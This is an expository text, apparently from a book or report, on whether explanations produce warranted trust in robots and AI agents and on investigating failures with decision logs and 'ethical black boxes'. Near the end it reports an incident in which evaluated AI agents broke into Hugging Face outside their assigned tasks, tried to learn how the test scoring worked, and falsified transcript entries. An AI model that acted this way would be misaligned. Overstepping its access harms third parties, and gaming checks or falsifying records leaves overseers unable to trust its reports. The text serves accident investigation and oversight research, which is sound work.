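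Similar problems have continued. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that robotaxis added to the gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. An alert that counts stationary cars, whatever has stopped them, could detect problems caused by both dark traffic lights and floods, while one that counts requests about dark traffic lights would miss a flood.

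## Testing whether explanations produce warranted trust

A carer can hear a faithful explanation from a care robot and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. To find out whether explanations help people rely on a system where it is reliable, and only there, researchers have to observe what people do after hearing them. They can measure four things:

- **Reported trust** is how much people say they trust the system, usually in a questionnaire.
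- **Prediction** is how often people correctly forecast what the system will do next.
- **Acceptance when right** is the share of the system's correct decisions that people go along with.
- **Acceptance when wrong** is the share of its wrong decisions that they go along with, which makes over-reliance a rate.

Trust is warranted when people accept most of a system's right decisions and few of its wrong ones. A questionnaire can't measure this, because it produces one score for the whole system. Someone who rates a robot six out of seven may accept everything it does, or may check its decisions carefully and usually find them right.

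*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) draws on John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 summary of research on trust in automation, which identified three foundations for such trust: performance (how consistently the system has worked), process (whether its methods suit the task) and purpose (what its designers intended it to do). Two carers could give the robot the same trust score, one because it has never dropped a tray and the other because its makers seem well-meaning. If it starts dropping trays, the first carer has more reason than the second to lower hers.

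Lee and See use "calibrated trust" to mean much the same as warranted trust, which the two acceptance rates measure. Testing whether people can predict the system's behaviour can't replace measuring these rates either. A carer may correctly predict that the robot will drive through a puddle but not realise that this is dangerous.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose the care robot makes 100 decisions in a trial, 80 of them right, and a carer accepts or rejects each one. Rejecting a wrong decision corrects it, but rejecting a right one introduces an error. The results below are invented.

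| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 70 | 76 |
| Right decisions rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 12 | 16 |
| Wrong decisions rejected | 8 | 4 |
| Correct outcomes | 78 | 80 |
| Total cost | 70 | 84 |

Counting correct outcomes is not enough to judge explanations, because some mistakes matter more than others. Explanations raise the number of correct outcomes from 78 to 80. But if the penalty is 1 point for rejecting a right decision and 5 points for accepting a wrong one, they also raise the total penalty from 12 × 5 + 10 = 70 points to 16 × 5 + 4 = 84.

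Whether explanations help depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong decision than to reject a right one. If it is *k* times as bad, the total harm is 12*k* + 10 without explanations and 16*k* + 4 with them. These totals are equal when *k* is 1.5, so explanations reduce harm below that point and increase it above. They might be worth having when the robot chooses which newspaper to bring, but not when it chooses which medicine.

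The carers can also be compared with someone who accepts or rejects every decision without paying attention. Accepting everything would also produce 80 correct outcomes, at a cost of 100. Rejecting everything would have a cost of 80, slightly lower than that of the carers who heard explanations. Without explanations, the carers did better than they would have with either strategy.

After hearing explanations, the carers accepted more decisions, both right and wrong. Their acceptance rate rose from 87.5% to 95% for right decisions and from 60% to 80% for wrong ones, so the gap between the two rates shrank from 27.5 percentage points to 15. They had become no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, but a questionnaire would probably record their greater acceptance as an increase in trust.

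A real trial would need to be bigger, because with only 20 wrong decisions in each condition, the difference between 12 and 16 could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80%, a researcher needs about 80 wrong decisions in each condition. That means 400 decisions per condition if the robot is right 80% of the time, but 8,000 if it is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore tend to use systems that make many mistakes, or plant mistakes themselves. People who see an error every few minutes are likely to check more carefully than carers who see one a month, so experiments may underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use.

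### Better ratings for the same behaviour

*Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (Stange and Kopp, 2020) examines how people judge a social robot that does something surprising or undesirable. The robot stated what it was doing, gave a reason such as a need, or combined the two into a causal explanation. Every kind of explanation made the behaviour seem more understandable and desirable, and causal explanations had the largest effect.

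Stating the robot's action worked about as well as giving a reason for it. This is a reason for caution about ratings of understanding, because a person who hears only what the robot is doing has learned nothing about why. The higher desirability ratings are also ambiguous, because the behaviour was the same with or without an explanation. An explanation that made a fault seem acceptable would also have raised these ratings.

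Better ratings of the behaviour don't always bring better ratings of the robot. In a later study, *Effects of Referring to Robot vs. User Needs in Self-Explanations of Undesirable Robot Behavior* (2021), Stange and Kopp found that explaining a robot's undesirable behaviour by referring to the user's needs did not make the robot seem more trustworthy. In her doctoral thesis, *Tell Me Why (and What)!* (2022), Stange reports that the effects of explanations varied with the type of behaviour.

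Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, note that research on how robots can regain people's trust has concentrated on apologies. An apology may be inappropriate if the robot surprised its human partner by doing the right thing for a reason the partner didn't know. They used an urban search-and-rescue scenario to examine explanations as an alternative way to avoid a loss of trust when a robot acts unexpectedly.

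A test of explanations should include unexpected decisions that are justified and ones that are mistaken. Suppose a rescue robot abandons the corridor it was searching. A good explanation should make its human partner more willing to accept the detour if the robot detected a gas leak, and less willing if it misread a sensor. If the test included only justified decisions, any explanation that reassured people would score well.

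The result of the detour can also affect trust. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, note that people increasingly tell robots what to achieve and leave them to work out how, which can lead to unexpected behaviour. Their experiment therefore examined both the robot's transparency and whether it reached its goal. If a study does not separate the two, a researcher might attribute trust to the explanation when it came from the robot's success.

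Trust can also recover without much information. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested ways of repairing trust with 319 participants in a simulated office evacuation. After making a mistake, the robot apologised, promised to do better or gave additional reasons to trust it. Each of these could restore trust if the robot waited until it next asked the person to follow it, but not if it responded right after the mistake.

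The additional reasons could have told people something useful about the robot, but an apology does not make its navigation more accurate, and neither does a promise unless somebody has repaired the fault. Trust restored by an apology or promise alone is warranted only by luck. Apologies and promises are therefore useful comparisons in a study of explanations. If an apology raises acceptance as much as an explanation does, people may not be responding to the explanation's content.

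### Following a robot that had just performed badly

In the same paper, Robinette, Howard and Wagner mention that in their earlier experiments a single mistake could greatly reduce people's trust. Devitt likewise writes that one inaccurate result can destroy trust in AI, whereas trust in other people usually survives a single incompetent act. One might therefore expect people to stop following a robot after seeing it fail.

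People may follow a robot in an emergency even after seeing it perform poorly. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), 26 people first interacted with a robot in an ordinary task, and half of them saw it guide them poorly. Minutes later, the researchers filled the building with artificial smoke and set off fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot. In small follow-up studies with other kinds of failure, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

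Only 13 of the 26 participants had seen the robot perform badly. Even if all 13 followed it, the sample is so small that the true rate among such people could be as low as about 75%. Some participants may have suspected that the fire was not real. Following a robot doesn't prove that a person trusts it, since someone in a smoky corridor may have no better idea. Participants may also have assumed that a robot present in an emergency was there to help, and Lee and See describe beliefs about a system's purpose as one foundation of trust.

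Still, having recent evidence that the robot was unreliable made no visible difference to what people did. This casts doubt on the hope that honestly explaining a robot's limits will be enough to prevent over-reliance. *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), a press release from the Georgia Institute of Technology, suggests that the more important question may be how to prevent people "from trusting these robots too much".

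### Operators of several unmanned vehicles

The most encouraging results come from military simulations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three versions of the agent. The recommended plan was wrong in three of each eight missions.

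One version showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasoning about factors such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. The most detailed version also included the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. Bhaskara gives the acceptance rates for the two fuller versions and their improvement over the simpler ones. The rest of this table is calculated from those figures.

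| What the agent showed | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Average correct choices in 8 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Here people became better at telling good advice from bad. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong recommendations widened from 31 percentage points to 54 with reasoning, and to 70 with uncertainty added. Reasoning significantly increased both acceptance of right recommendations and rejection of wrong ones. Adding uncertainty significantly increased only the rejection of wrong ones. People neither took longer to decide nor reported a heavier workload.

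People relied on the agent more appropriately after seeing its reasoning, but they did not report significantly more trust in it, so the questionnaire alone would have missed much of the improvement. According to Bhaskara, trust in how the agent analysed information did not differ significantly between the versions. Trust in its decisions was significantly higher with the most detailed version than with the plans alone, but reasoning by itself made no significant difference.

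The experiment's design made explanations more likely to help. The agent made errors because its reasoning left out information, such as the commander's intentions or intelligence reports, that participants received in messages. When the agent listed what it had considered, they could notice what was missing. The information in the explanations was also always accurate. And because there were only two plans, rejecting the wrong one meant choosing the right one, but an operator who has to invent an alternative might reject bad advice and then do something worse.

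Wright and colleagues' experiment, which Bhaskara also reviews, suggests that extra detail can undo the benefit. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent suggested changes of route. When the agent gave its reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. When it also said how long ago it had received that information, the improvement disappeared. This detail, though seemingly relevant, may have left people unsure what to make of the advice.

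Their trust scores did not differ significantly overall between the three versions, but there was a slight trend towards lowest trust in the version with the reason alone. People accepted the fewest wrong suggestions with that version, so a company that chose its design by questionnaire might have rejected the best one.

The evidence on displaying uncertainty is mixed. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues, people monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. They trusted it more when it displayed its reasoning and the predicted results of its actions. When it also displayed its uncertainty, trust did not differ significantly from trust in any other version. This result is hard to judge, because a robot may deserve less trust when it is uncertain.

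Bhaskara found five studies of this kind. In some cases they support a link between explanations and improved reliance. But Bhaskara notes that none directly tested whether people's understanding of the system had become more accurate, which is how explanations are usually thought to improve reliance.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) begin *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with a flaw in earlier experiments. Many had found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI system explained its advice, but the AI alone was more accurate still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people using the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. If only accuracy mattered, it would have been best to let the AI decide alone. In such a study, any explanation that makes people agree with the AI more often will appear to help.

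The researchers therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of people. Their study had 1,626 users and three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 people, who earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The review tasks paid an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn just by copying the AI.

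Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and the rest also saw an explanation. For beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82% accuracy, and people who saw the answer and confidence score averaged 89%, better than either the person or the AI alone. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's chosen answer averaged 88%, which was not significantly different. In the other two tasks, adding explanations also did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence score.

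The averages combine two opposing effects. Explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right, but made them less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. The invented trial had the same pattern, with carers accepting more right decisions and more wrong ones.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy, which also depends on whether they can find a better answer themselves, did not improve.

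When a human expert prepared these adaptive explanations for the beer reviews, 70% of the participants who saw them considered the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. But the participants who saw the explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the score.

In the review tasks, the software explained an answer by highlighting words or phrases that supported it, using a separate method applied to the AI after training. No automatic method produced reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones. When the AI chose wrongly, participants read a plausible argument for its choice that had nothing to do with how it had made that choice. The logic results are therefore evidence that good arguments persuade people, but little evidence of what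 a faithful explanation would have done.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. People working alone could usually judge those reviews correctly, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

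This fits the vehicle experiment, where operators had the information they needed to recognise a bad plan. In both experiments, explanations helped people catch errors when they had a good independent basis for judging the answer. Two experiments are not enough to establish a rule, and the tasks differed in many other ways, but researchers could easily test this by giving only some participants the relevant information.

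Researchers should also be careful about testing whether people can predict a model's output instead of testing the decisions they make with its help. Bansal and colleagues cite evidence that the two tests may lead to different conclusions. The earlier StarCraft experiment measured people's predictions and self-reported trust, but not whether they would have relied on the agent at the right times.

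### The average of 90 studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of experiments and surveys. They searched three databases for papers published between 2017 and 2024, found 1,305 and kept 90 that met their statistical criteria. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that correlation gives 0.04, so differences in explainability accounted for roughly 4% of the differences in trust.

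The correlation was statistically significant, and a check for missing studies suggested little bias towards publishing positive results. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the scale they use.

The results also varied a lot between studies, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. A rough calculation from their figures suggests the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, so a designer can't assume the average effect will apply to a particular robot.

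Most of these studies can't show whether the trust was warranted. Sixty of the 90 measured trust by questionnaire, and the others mainly used interviews and observation. A correlation also doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, because people who already trust a system may be more likely to find it understandable.

A deeper problem with averaging trust is that a good explanation should sometimes lower it. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, who argue that interpretable models may create distrust as well as trust, because "they simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". Suppose half the systems in a collection of studies were good and half were bad, and explanations worked perfectly. Trust would rise in the good systems and fall in the bad ones, so the average effect could be zero. If the explanations just made every system look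 good, trust would rise in both groups, and the average would look much better.

The small correlation counts against the more commercial claim that explaining a system will reliably make people trust it, but it doesn't show whether explanations work as a safeguard.

### Language-model agents

Atf and Lewis concentrated on AI that does not generate text or images, so their average is weak evidence about agents that use language models. Winikoff's 2026 experiments, which found no clear benefit from giving explanations, used BDI agents. A language model's fluent but unfaithful explanation of a wrong action resembles the arguments for wrong answers in Bansal and colleagues' logic task.

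A test of such an agent should therefore separate what an explanation contains from how convincing it sounds. Suppose programmers review 400 changes proposed by a coding agent, and the testers have planted faults in 80 of them. One group sees only the changes, a second also sees the agent's explanations, and a third instead sees the changes with explanations of the same length and style that argue for each change without using any information about how the agent made it.

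If the second and third groups accept equally many faulty changes, and more than the first, the explanations work by persuasion. If only the second group rejects more faulty changes while still accepting the sound ones, the content of the explanations is helping. The testers should also record how often people run the program or look at the log, because an explanation can do harm by making people stop checking.

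People don't always approve these agents' changes one by one. When an agent works unsupervised, they decide whether to start it, how long to leave it alone and when to stop it. To test whether their trust is warranted, researchers can measure how often people interrupt work that is going well and how often they leave the agent running after it has gone wrong. Researchers also need to record when people stop the agent, because stopping it after it has deleted a database counts as a rejection but doesn't prevent the harm.

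### Needed, helpful or sufficient

People don't always need to understand a system's decisions in order to trust it, although the argument for explanation assumes they do. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Cech and Wagner of a digital platform that showed residents of a Vienna district their carbon footprints. The participants valued the explanations of how the platform worked, but they trusted it mainly because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking profit. Other people rely on systems they don't understand, as those in the staged fire did.

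The claim is more defensible if it is limited to warranted trust, which people in the smoky corridor did not have, but even warranted trust does not always require an explanation. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, people who saw a confidence score without an explanation did better than they or the AI did alone. A long record of good performance can also justify relying on a system, as long as the conditions stay the same.

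Explanations can still help. They clearly helped the vehicle operators, who rejected 55% of the wrong plans when shown no reasons and 81% when shown reasons and uncertainty. The case for them is strongest when a person knows something relevant that the system has not considered. A list of what the system did consider then lets that person see the omission, which a general confidence score or a good track record would not reveal.

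Explanations are not sufficient for warranted trust either. People also need the knowledge and time to evaluate an explanation, and some way to act on their conclusion. The nursing home's carer might hear that the robot is bringing a resident her usual tablets because it is eight o'clock. If nobody has told the carer that the doctor changed the prescription, the explanation will sound reasonable.

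### Surprises that nobody scripted

The argument for explanation depends most on unforeseen circumstances, but none of the experiments described here involved one in the strict sense. The smoke in the evacuation study surprised the participants, but the researchers had planned it. Mercado and colleagues decided in advance which recommendations would be wrong. Nobody programmed the AI's mistakes in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, but the researchers selected the reviews so that its accuracy would be 84%, and the reviews were ordinary.

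Experimenters have good reasons for this. They need every participant to face the same situation, and they need to know the right answer to score the responses. The StarCraft experiment came closest, since half its test clips showed behaviour new to the participants, but the rules of the game and the available actions stayed the same.

Results from tests with planned surprises may not carry over to unforeseen ones. Explanations use the categories that designers gave the system, and an unforeseen circumstance may not fit any of them. During the San Francisco power cut, a robotaxi could have given an accurate explanation that it was waiting for confirmation at a dark traffic light. Someone who heard this would have expected it to move within seconds, because the explanation left out the queue of requests from hundreds of other cars.

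Researchers can make the test more realistic by keeping the scenarios secret from the designers. The maker of the care robot would first finalize its software and explanations. A separate group of carers, relatives and firefighters would then invent situations, and a safety reviewer would remove any that were too dangerous to stage. Before the test, two sets of carers would work with the robot for a month, one with its explanations and one without.

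Before each situation began, both groups would predict what the robot would do and decide whether to let it continue, with someone standing by to stop it. The researchers could then compare the groups' predictions and both kinds of acceptance, and ask about trust separately. If explanations prepare people for the unexpected, the first group should intervene more often when the robot is about to do harm, and no more often when it isn't. The researchers could use each scenario only once for a given design, because the maker would know about it after the trial.

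## Recording decisions and explaining a failure afterwards

No test covers every situation, so some systems will fail in use, and someone will have to find out why. The system's own explanation isn't enough, because the system may have acted on a false belief, as the rover did when it mistook a shadow for a box. If the care robot never detected a resident's fall, the only reason it can give for not calling for help is that nobody had fallen.

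To find out why the robot was wrong, an investigator needs a decision record, which is a time-stamped log of what the system sensed, concluded, chose and did. If the camera picture from that moment shows the resident on the floor, the recognition software probably failed, but if it shows the back of an armchair, the robot was in the wrong place. People can also use the record to investigate questions that no developer prepared an answer for. The robot's explanation is still useful because it can direct investigators to the right few seconds of a long log.

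### The ethical black box

Aircraft carry flight data recorders to help investigators explain failures. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed an equivalent for robots, called an "ethical black box". In a summary for bidt, Jirotka describes a standard device that continuously logs the system's internal state, key decisions and samples of its sensor data. According to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, the law should require one in every robot and in some AI systems.

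Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, developed the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The box holds one record that identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, one that summarises the log, and as many operating records as fit in its memory. An operating record can include:

- the command to each motor and the position the motor actually reached
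- readings from touch, infrared, temperature and movement sensors
- the battery charge and network connection
- sound clips and camera pictures
- text commands and the robot's replies
- the robot's decision and the reason for it.

When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect what the robot does.

Nearly all of these fields are optional, which is a serious weakness. An operating record must include the time on the robot's clock and a checksum (a number used to detect corrupted data), but it doesn't have to include a decision. A robot could therefore meet the draft standard with the same gap in its log as the nursing home's robot. The checksum also offers little protection against tampering, because someone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum. Winikoff suggests separate hardware and encryption to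 make such records harder to falsify.

The period a log covers depends on its memory and how often it records. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) gives 17 to 25 hours as typical for a flight recorder and as little as 30 seconds for a car's recorder. Thirty seconds may be enough for a crash that people notice immediately, but not for a fall that nobody discovers for an hour.

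The draft standard also proposes using the log to answer users' "why" questions. Winfield and colleagues note that this breaks the one-way rule if the robot reads its own black box. One solution would be to give the explainer a separate copy of the reasons and prevent the robot from reading the investigators' record.

### Privacy in a home

A home robot that saves one picture a second saves 86,400 pictures a day. Some will show the resident undressed, and others will show visitors and carers who never agreed to be photographed. Even without pictures, a log of people's positions can reveal how often a resident gets up at night.

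The maker could have the robot save all pictures briefly before overwriting them, and let a person stop the overwriting after an accident. This would be better than protecting privacy by saving pictures only when the robot detects an accident, because a robot that misses a fall would save no pictures of it, and that is when investigators need them most.

Different data also need different time limits. The robot could keep pictures and sound for a day, but data on its battery, network connection and sensor faults for months. Those data reveal much less about people, and investigators may need them to find damage that built up slowly. For some systems, the law sets a minimum time for keeping logs.

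Nobody has settled who may read the log. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) covers only the data and their format, which is why Winfield calls it incomplete. In aviation, according to Winfield and colleagues, people may use information from major accident investigations only to improve safety, and not, for instance, to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. The nursing home could adopt a similar rule so that managers couldn't use the log to check on carers' breaks. But a complete ban on other uses would also stop an injured resident from using the log to claim compensation, so she or her representative should probably have a separate right to see it.

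### From the record to the causes

After an accident, an investigator with a decision record can work through five steps:

1. **Secure the record.** Copy it before the robot overwrites it and before anyone restarts, repairs or updates the robot. Keep a copy of the software too, because step 4 requires it.
2. **Build a timeline.** Put the robot's log, other machines' logs and witnesses' accounts in order.
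3. **Identify what the system believed.** Compare each belief that affected the decision with evidence of what was really there.
4. **Replay the decision with one fact changed.** This shows whether the fact mattered, as when Debrief removed facts from its simulated pilot's situation.
5. **Separate the immediate cause from the causes behind it.** Ask which design choices made the failure possible, and which decisions by the maker or operator left it uncorrected.

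The second step can go wrong if the clocks disagree. Suppose a floor sensor recorded a fall at 3:01 and the robot recorded losing its network connection at 3:02. The robot seems to have had a minute to send an alarm. But if its clock was two minutes fast, it had lost the connection at 3:00, before the fall. The draft standard requires each operating record to include both the robot's time and the black box's, so an investigator can correct for any difference between them. To align those two clocks with the floor sensor's, the investigator needs an event that both systems recorded, such as somebody switching off the power.

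For the last two steps, Winfield and colleagues recommend *why-because analysis*. Investigators draw a graph with the accident at the top and its causes underneath, including things that should have happened but didn't. One event counts as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Investigators can often apply this test by reasoning, without rerunning any software.

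### A fall in a smart home

Winfield and colleagues illustrate their approach with an invented accident. Rose, an elderly woman, has a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor, and the robot has not raised the alarm. Because the evidence is also invented, the example shows how an investigation could proceed, but not how well it would work.

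| Question | What the log contained | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Rose fall? | No record of the fall | Rose remembered standing on a chair to reach a high cupboard |
| What was the robot doing? | Its position, and its spoken requests for help with a lost connection | The paramedic saw it moving between the living area and the kitchen for no apparent reason |
| Why did it miss the fall? | Intermittent loss of contact with the home's communication hub, and faulty data from its camera and other sensors | The cleaner wiped it all over with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required |
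| Why did nothing else raise the alarm? | The same lost connection | Rose had not put on her alarm bracelet, and was too weak for the robot to hear her from more than two metres away |

The investigators concluded that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. They could have identified the connection and sensor faults from the log alone, but not the cleaning rule that had almost certainly damaged the sensors. They would have known only that the robot was wandering about if they had relied solely on the witnesses.

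The team concluded that the robot's connection problems coincided with the fall, but the log contained no record of the fall, and the paper doesn't explain how they knew when it happened. The time of the fall would matter a great deal in a real investigation.

The case also shows that changing one fact at a time can miss causes. If Rose had worn her bracelet, the alarm would still have failed, because the bracelet's signal went through the same hub. If the sensors had been undamaged, the robot might have detected the fall, but it still couldn't have called anyone. The test therefore rules out both the missing bracelet and the disinfectant as causes, yet the damaged sensors might still have prevented an alarm even if the connection had worked. Debrief could miss causes in the same way, so investigators should also try changing facts in pairs.

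The recommendations address all three weaknesses. They include a backup connection over the mobile network and a daily reminder about the bracelet. The robot should also report network faults to an engineer instead of asking Rose for help. The complex should stop cleaning the robot with disinfectant. It did so to control infection, so it would have to find another cleaning method.

In April 2022, the researchers staged a pilot version of the accident with a real robot and volunteers. Two investigators, who had not been told what would happen, inspected the scene, read the log and interviewed the witnesses. Winfield reports that they correctly worked out the robot's role, but he withheld the details so that the researchers could repeat the exercise. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the log contributed, which is one of the questions the RoboTIPS project set out to answer.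 A second pair of investigators with the same witnesses but no log would provide a comparison.

### A powered suit with missing data

The same project staged another accident in February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse scene in which a worker, Paul, wore an exoskeleton, a powered suit that helped him lift boxes. He argued with a colleague, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then carried on alone until a box hit him in the face.

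The suit's black box was designed to record 12 values once a second. Six covered the electrical signals from Paul's arm muscles and the resulting commands to the suit. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, a fault stopped the box from recording the muscle signals.

The colleague said that Paul had pushed him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement by the suit at the time, which supported Paul, but without the muscle data the investigators couldn't be confident. The log also had only one entry per second, and a push can take less time than that.

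They were much more confident about the second accident. Every value in the log fell to zero, which they took as clear evidence that the suit had lost power. They were right, because the researchers had disconnected it. In a real accident, investigators would also have to rule out a fault in the recorder, which sent its data to a laptop over a wireless link.

The investigators also concluded that the power failed while Paul was lifting a box. The script called for this, but for safety the researchers had cut the power when he wasn't moving a box. The investigators probably relied on Paul's account for this detail. Comparing his account carefully with the elbow data might have revealed the discrepancy.

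The investigators recommended that managers' instructions to stop work be mandatory. They also recommended that the suit not freeze under a load when its power fails, and that it warn the wearer if the muscle sensors stop working, a fault they had discovered only because data were missing.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise published their reports in January 2024.

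Exponent found that the robotaxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software's fallback for a side impact was to pull over out of traffic, so the car drove on with the pedestrian underneath. A camera had her lower legs in view throughout, but after the impact the software did not classify or track her as a person.

The immediate cause of the dragging was therefore that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. If the car had given a side impact as its reason for pulling over, the explanation would have been faithful to the software's processing but wrong about the collision. The design cause was a fallback that allowed the car to move before its software had located the pedestrian. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision.

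The car's data were good enough to reconstruct the accident, but the company controlled who learned what was in them. Quinn Emanuel found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. In those meetings, staff tried to show the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not point out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find enough evidence to conclude that anyone had meant to mislead regulators.

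On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That admission went further than the finding of the law firm Cruise had hired. These events show how the company lost regulators' confidence, but not how much passengers' trust fell.

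### AI agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on records of the agents' actions, their messages to each other and the reasoning they wrote down.

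In an early report based on OpenAI's account, The Decoder said the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scoring worked. Many had been unintentionally given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They also believed that the scoring software would check how they had reached their answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up that check, so much of the agents' effort was based on a false belief. In their written reasoning, agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined it anyway.

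The investigators call their answers preliminary and are less confident in them than in their findings about simpler incidents, partly because there were so many records to read. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If each transcript had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute full-time would need over 30 years to finish them.

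The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, so they delegated most of the transcript reading to agents using GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators found no case of it lying to them but couldn't rule that out.

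The records were also imperfect in ways that affect a timeline:

- **Gaps.** The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on their main communication channel, and most transcripts seemed to be missing something.
- **Times.** Individual actions had no time stamps, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against the exact times of 20 actions.
- **False entries.** Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases that the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but more successful falsification might have left no trace.

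The ethical black box's one-way flow would not have prevented all of this. It stops the box from influencing the robot, but a system that can falsify data before they reach the box can still produce a false record. The recorder therefore has to take its data from a point the system can't alter. The agents' written reasoning may also be incomplete, as the hint tests showed for other models.

Wijk and colleagues also couldn't replay the decisions of most of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of them and they had no access to it. They could infer from the transcripts that the supposed scoring check influenced the agents, but they couldn't test what the same model would have done if it had been told there was no such check.

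### Who controls the evidence

OpenAI set the dates that the METR investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. The agreed questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigation therefore addressed the agents' apparent reasons but not most of the design and organisational causes.

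OpenAI also twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data, which greatly reduced the gaps. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgements about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

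National agencies investigate serious aviation accidents, but when Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2020, no equivalent agency existed for robots that work among people. They recommended that an independent leader run each investigation with independent experts and a senior engineer from the manufacturer, who would help the team obtain and understand the data. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading.

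Without waiting for a new agency, a nursing home can require in its contract that an independent person copy the robot's log after an accident, before the maker's engineers touch the machine. The contract should also require the maker to supply the software needed to read the log and to preserve the version of the robot's software that was running at the time.
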